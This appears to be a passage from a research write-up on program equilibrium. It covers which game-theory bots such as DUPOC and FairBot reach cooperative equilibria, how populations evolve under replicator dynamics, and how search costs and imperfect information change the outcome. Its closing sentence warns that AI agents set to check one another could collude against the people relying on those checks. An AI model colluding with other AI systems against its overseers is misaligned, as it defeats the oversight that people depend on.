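| Full cooperation | DUPOC alone; 2/3 CooperateBot and 1/3 DUPOC; 2/3 TitForTatBot and 1/3 DUPOC; 2/3 CooperateBot, 2/9 TitForTatBot and 1/9 DUPOC | 16 | 1 |
| Partial cooperation | 1/2 CooperateBot, 1/3 OBot and 1/6 EBot | 1 | 11/18 |
| Full defection | DefectBot alone; 2/3 DefectBot and 1/3 OBot | 4 | 0 |

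In the first group, any of one player's four mixtures can be paired with any of the other player's four, which gives 16 pairs. Each player gets 2 in every pair and 1.5 in the partly cooperative equilibrium.

Both players use DUPOC with probability at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and no other program appears in all of them. The minimum follows from considering deviations to DefectBot and OBot. In equilibrium, neither can earn more than the cooperative payoff of 2. DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and nothing from TitForTatBot or DUPOC, so CooperateBot's probability can be at most 2/3. OBot gets 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and nothing from DUPOC. When CooperateBot's probability is 2/3, it contributes 4/3 to OBot's average payoff, so TitForTatBot's probability can be at most 2/9, leaving at least 1/9 for DUPOC.

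CUPOD appears in none of the 21 equilibria. When Duclaux and colleagues removed it from the library, the number of extreme equilibria and the programs used in the cooperative ones stayed the same.

DUPOC's special position depends on what else is in the library, though. None of the eight programs randomizes. The ε-grounded FairBot's results against them follow from the programs' definitions and the matches already derived, and with ε = 0.1 they are:

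| Opponent | Average payoff to the ε-grounded FairBot |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot, TitForTatBot, DUPOC, CUPOD | 2 each |
| DBot, EBot | 1.79 each |
| OBot | 0.11 |
| DefectBot | -0.1 |

If it joined the library as a ninth program, it would average 1.51 against all nine, behind DUPOC at 1.89 and TitForTatBot at 1.67. It cooperates at least 90% of the time with DBot and EBot, so it forgoes the extra points that DUPOC gets by exploiting them.

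The ε-grounded FairBot also deters defectors, because no opponent averages more than 2 against it, so two copies of it are an equilibrium. It protects CooperateBot less well than DUPOC does. A mixture of CooperateBot and this FairBot is an equilibrium only if the FairBot's probability is at least about 85%, compared with 33% for DUPOC. A probability of 37% would be enough to deter DefectBot, but DBot and EBot raise the threshold because they get 3 from CooperateBot and still average 1.83 against the FairBot, which cooperates with them 91% of the time. With this FairBot in the library, full cooperation would no longer require DUPOC, only some program that cooperates with its own copy and gives a defector a low payoff.

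### Which equilibrium a population reaches

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so the equilibria alone do not determine what designers would end up playing. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations with replicator dynamics, a standard model of selection. In this model, programs meet at random, and each program's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its average payoff minus the population's average.

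When all eight programs are equally common, for example, the population's average payoff is about 1.03. DUPOC's share then grows at a rate of 0.84, while CUPOD's shrinks at 0.16 and DBot's at 1.03. Average payoffs change as the shares do, so the ranking can change later.

All 1,000 simulated populations, each started from a randomly drawn mixture, reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DUPOC all survived. DUPOC survived in every run, with a final share between 15% and 100%, and CUPOD survived in none. In a population of the three survivors, CUPOD gets 2 from CooperateBot and TitForTatBot but -1 from DUPOC. It therefore earns less than the others by three times DUPOC's share, or at least 0.45 per match.

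The result weakens a little with the ten-program library, which adds CupodTrollBot and its counterpart DupocTrollBot. With this library, 97.5% of the sampled populations reached full cooperation. DupocTrollBot defects only against a program whose text is exactly DUPOC's, so it cooperates even with DefectBot. DefectBot gets 3 against it while DUPOC gets 0, so DUPOC can become very rare before DupocTrollBot dies out.

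A rare DUPOC recovers slowly among defectors because it gains only when it meets a copy of itself. When its share of the population is d, its average payoff is 2d. It needs about 500,000 units of time to become common from a share of one in a million, and about 500 million from one in a billion. In 23 of the runs, the population was still defecting after a billion units.

When CIMCIC and DIMDID were also added, all sampled populations cooperated again. CIMCIC plays the same moves as DUPOC against the original eight programs, but the troll does not defect against it because CIMCIC's text is different. Relying on one published program leaves cooperators vulnerable to trolls, and adding a second design with the same behavior removes that weakness.

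If failure certificates fit within the budget, 95.9% of populations from the original library reach full cooperation, and the other 41 runs are still at full defection after a billion units. The answer to the open question about proof length therefore changes the numbers slightly but not the most common outcome.

### What a price on searching would do

These simulations don't penalize DUPOC for searching. In a fully cooperative population, CooperateBot and DUPOC both get 2, so even a small penalty κ per search would let CooperateBot do better and spread, until DefectBot could exploit it.

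For a population of just these three programs, we can derive the shares at which all three do equally well: 1/3 for DUPOC, κ for DefectBot and 2/3 - κ for CooperateBot. With κ = 0.03, the shares are 33% DUPOC, 3% DefectBot and 64% CooperateBot. DefectBot's share equals κ, the payoff DUPOC loses by searching, because DUPOC has to recover that loss in the matches where it avoids being exploited.

The balance is unstable. If DUPOC's share falls slightly, DefectBot spreads, which makes DUPOC advantageous again, but under replicator dynamics each swing is a little larger than the last. Eventually DUPOC becomes so rare that its gains from cooperating with its own copies no longer make up for the payoff it loses by searching. DefectBot then takes over, and the population ends in mutual defection however small κ is. New entrants could prevent this by reintroducing DUPOC, and a program that searched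 only some of the time might do better. Still, the perfect record of cooperation depends on analysis not reducing a program's payoff.

### When a program knows only roughly whom it faces

Duclaux and colleagues also ran a version in which programs don't read their opponent's code. They receive only probabilities for the eight programs they might be facing, and use a caution parameter, α, to decide whether to cooperate. A high α makes them defect when in doubt. For example, if DUPOC receives a 60% chance that its opponent is another DUPOC and a 40% chance that it is DefectBot, it cooperates when α is 0.5 and defects when α is 0.7.

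The experiment varied how much the probabilities reveal, measured as the fraction of the initial uncertainty they remove, from 0 for nothing to 1 for the opponent's exact identity. In one version, programs are hard to tell apart if they play similar moves, and in the other, if their code looks alike. For each α, there is a lowest level of information at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution α | Lowest level, similarity by moves | Lowest level, similarity by code |
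|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every simulated population reached full cooperation at or above this level. Below it, none did, and nearly all ended in mutual defection. The exceptions were in three narrow ranges in the first version, where the population cycled and about 20% of matches ended in mutual cooperation. At α = 0.8, for example, every equilibrium is mutual defection at an information level of 0.47, and every simulated population cooperates fully at 0.48.

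Programs that demand more certainty need much better information before they can cooperate, and those that demand complete certainty need complete information. This is the strongest experimental evidence against defecting whenever in doubt. However, all the programs in a run share the same α, so the experiment does not test whether one designer would gain by choosing a lower α than everyone else, and a less cautious program can be exploited when its information is poor. The clean thresholds also assume that failure certificates don't fit within the budget. If they do fit, the more cautious programs can also cooperate in some ranges of poor information, with ranges in between where full cooperation is impossible.

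Duclaux and colleagues see the spread of cooperation as a danger as well as a benefit, because AI agents assigned to check one another could use the same transparency to collude against the people relying on those checks.
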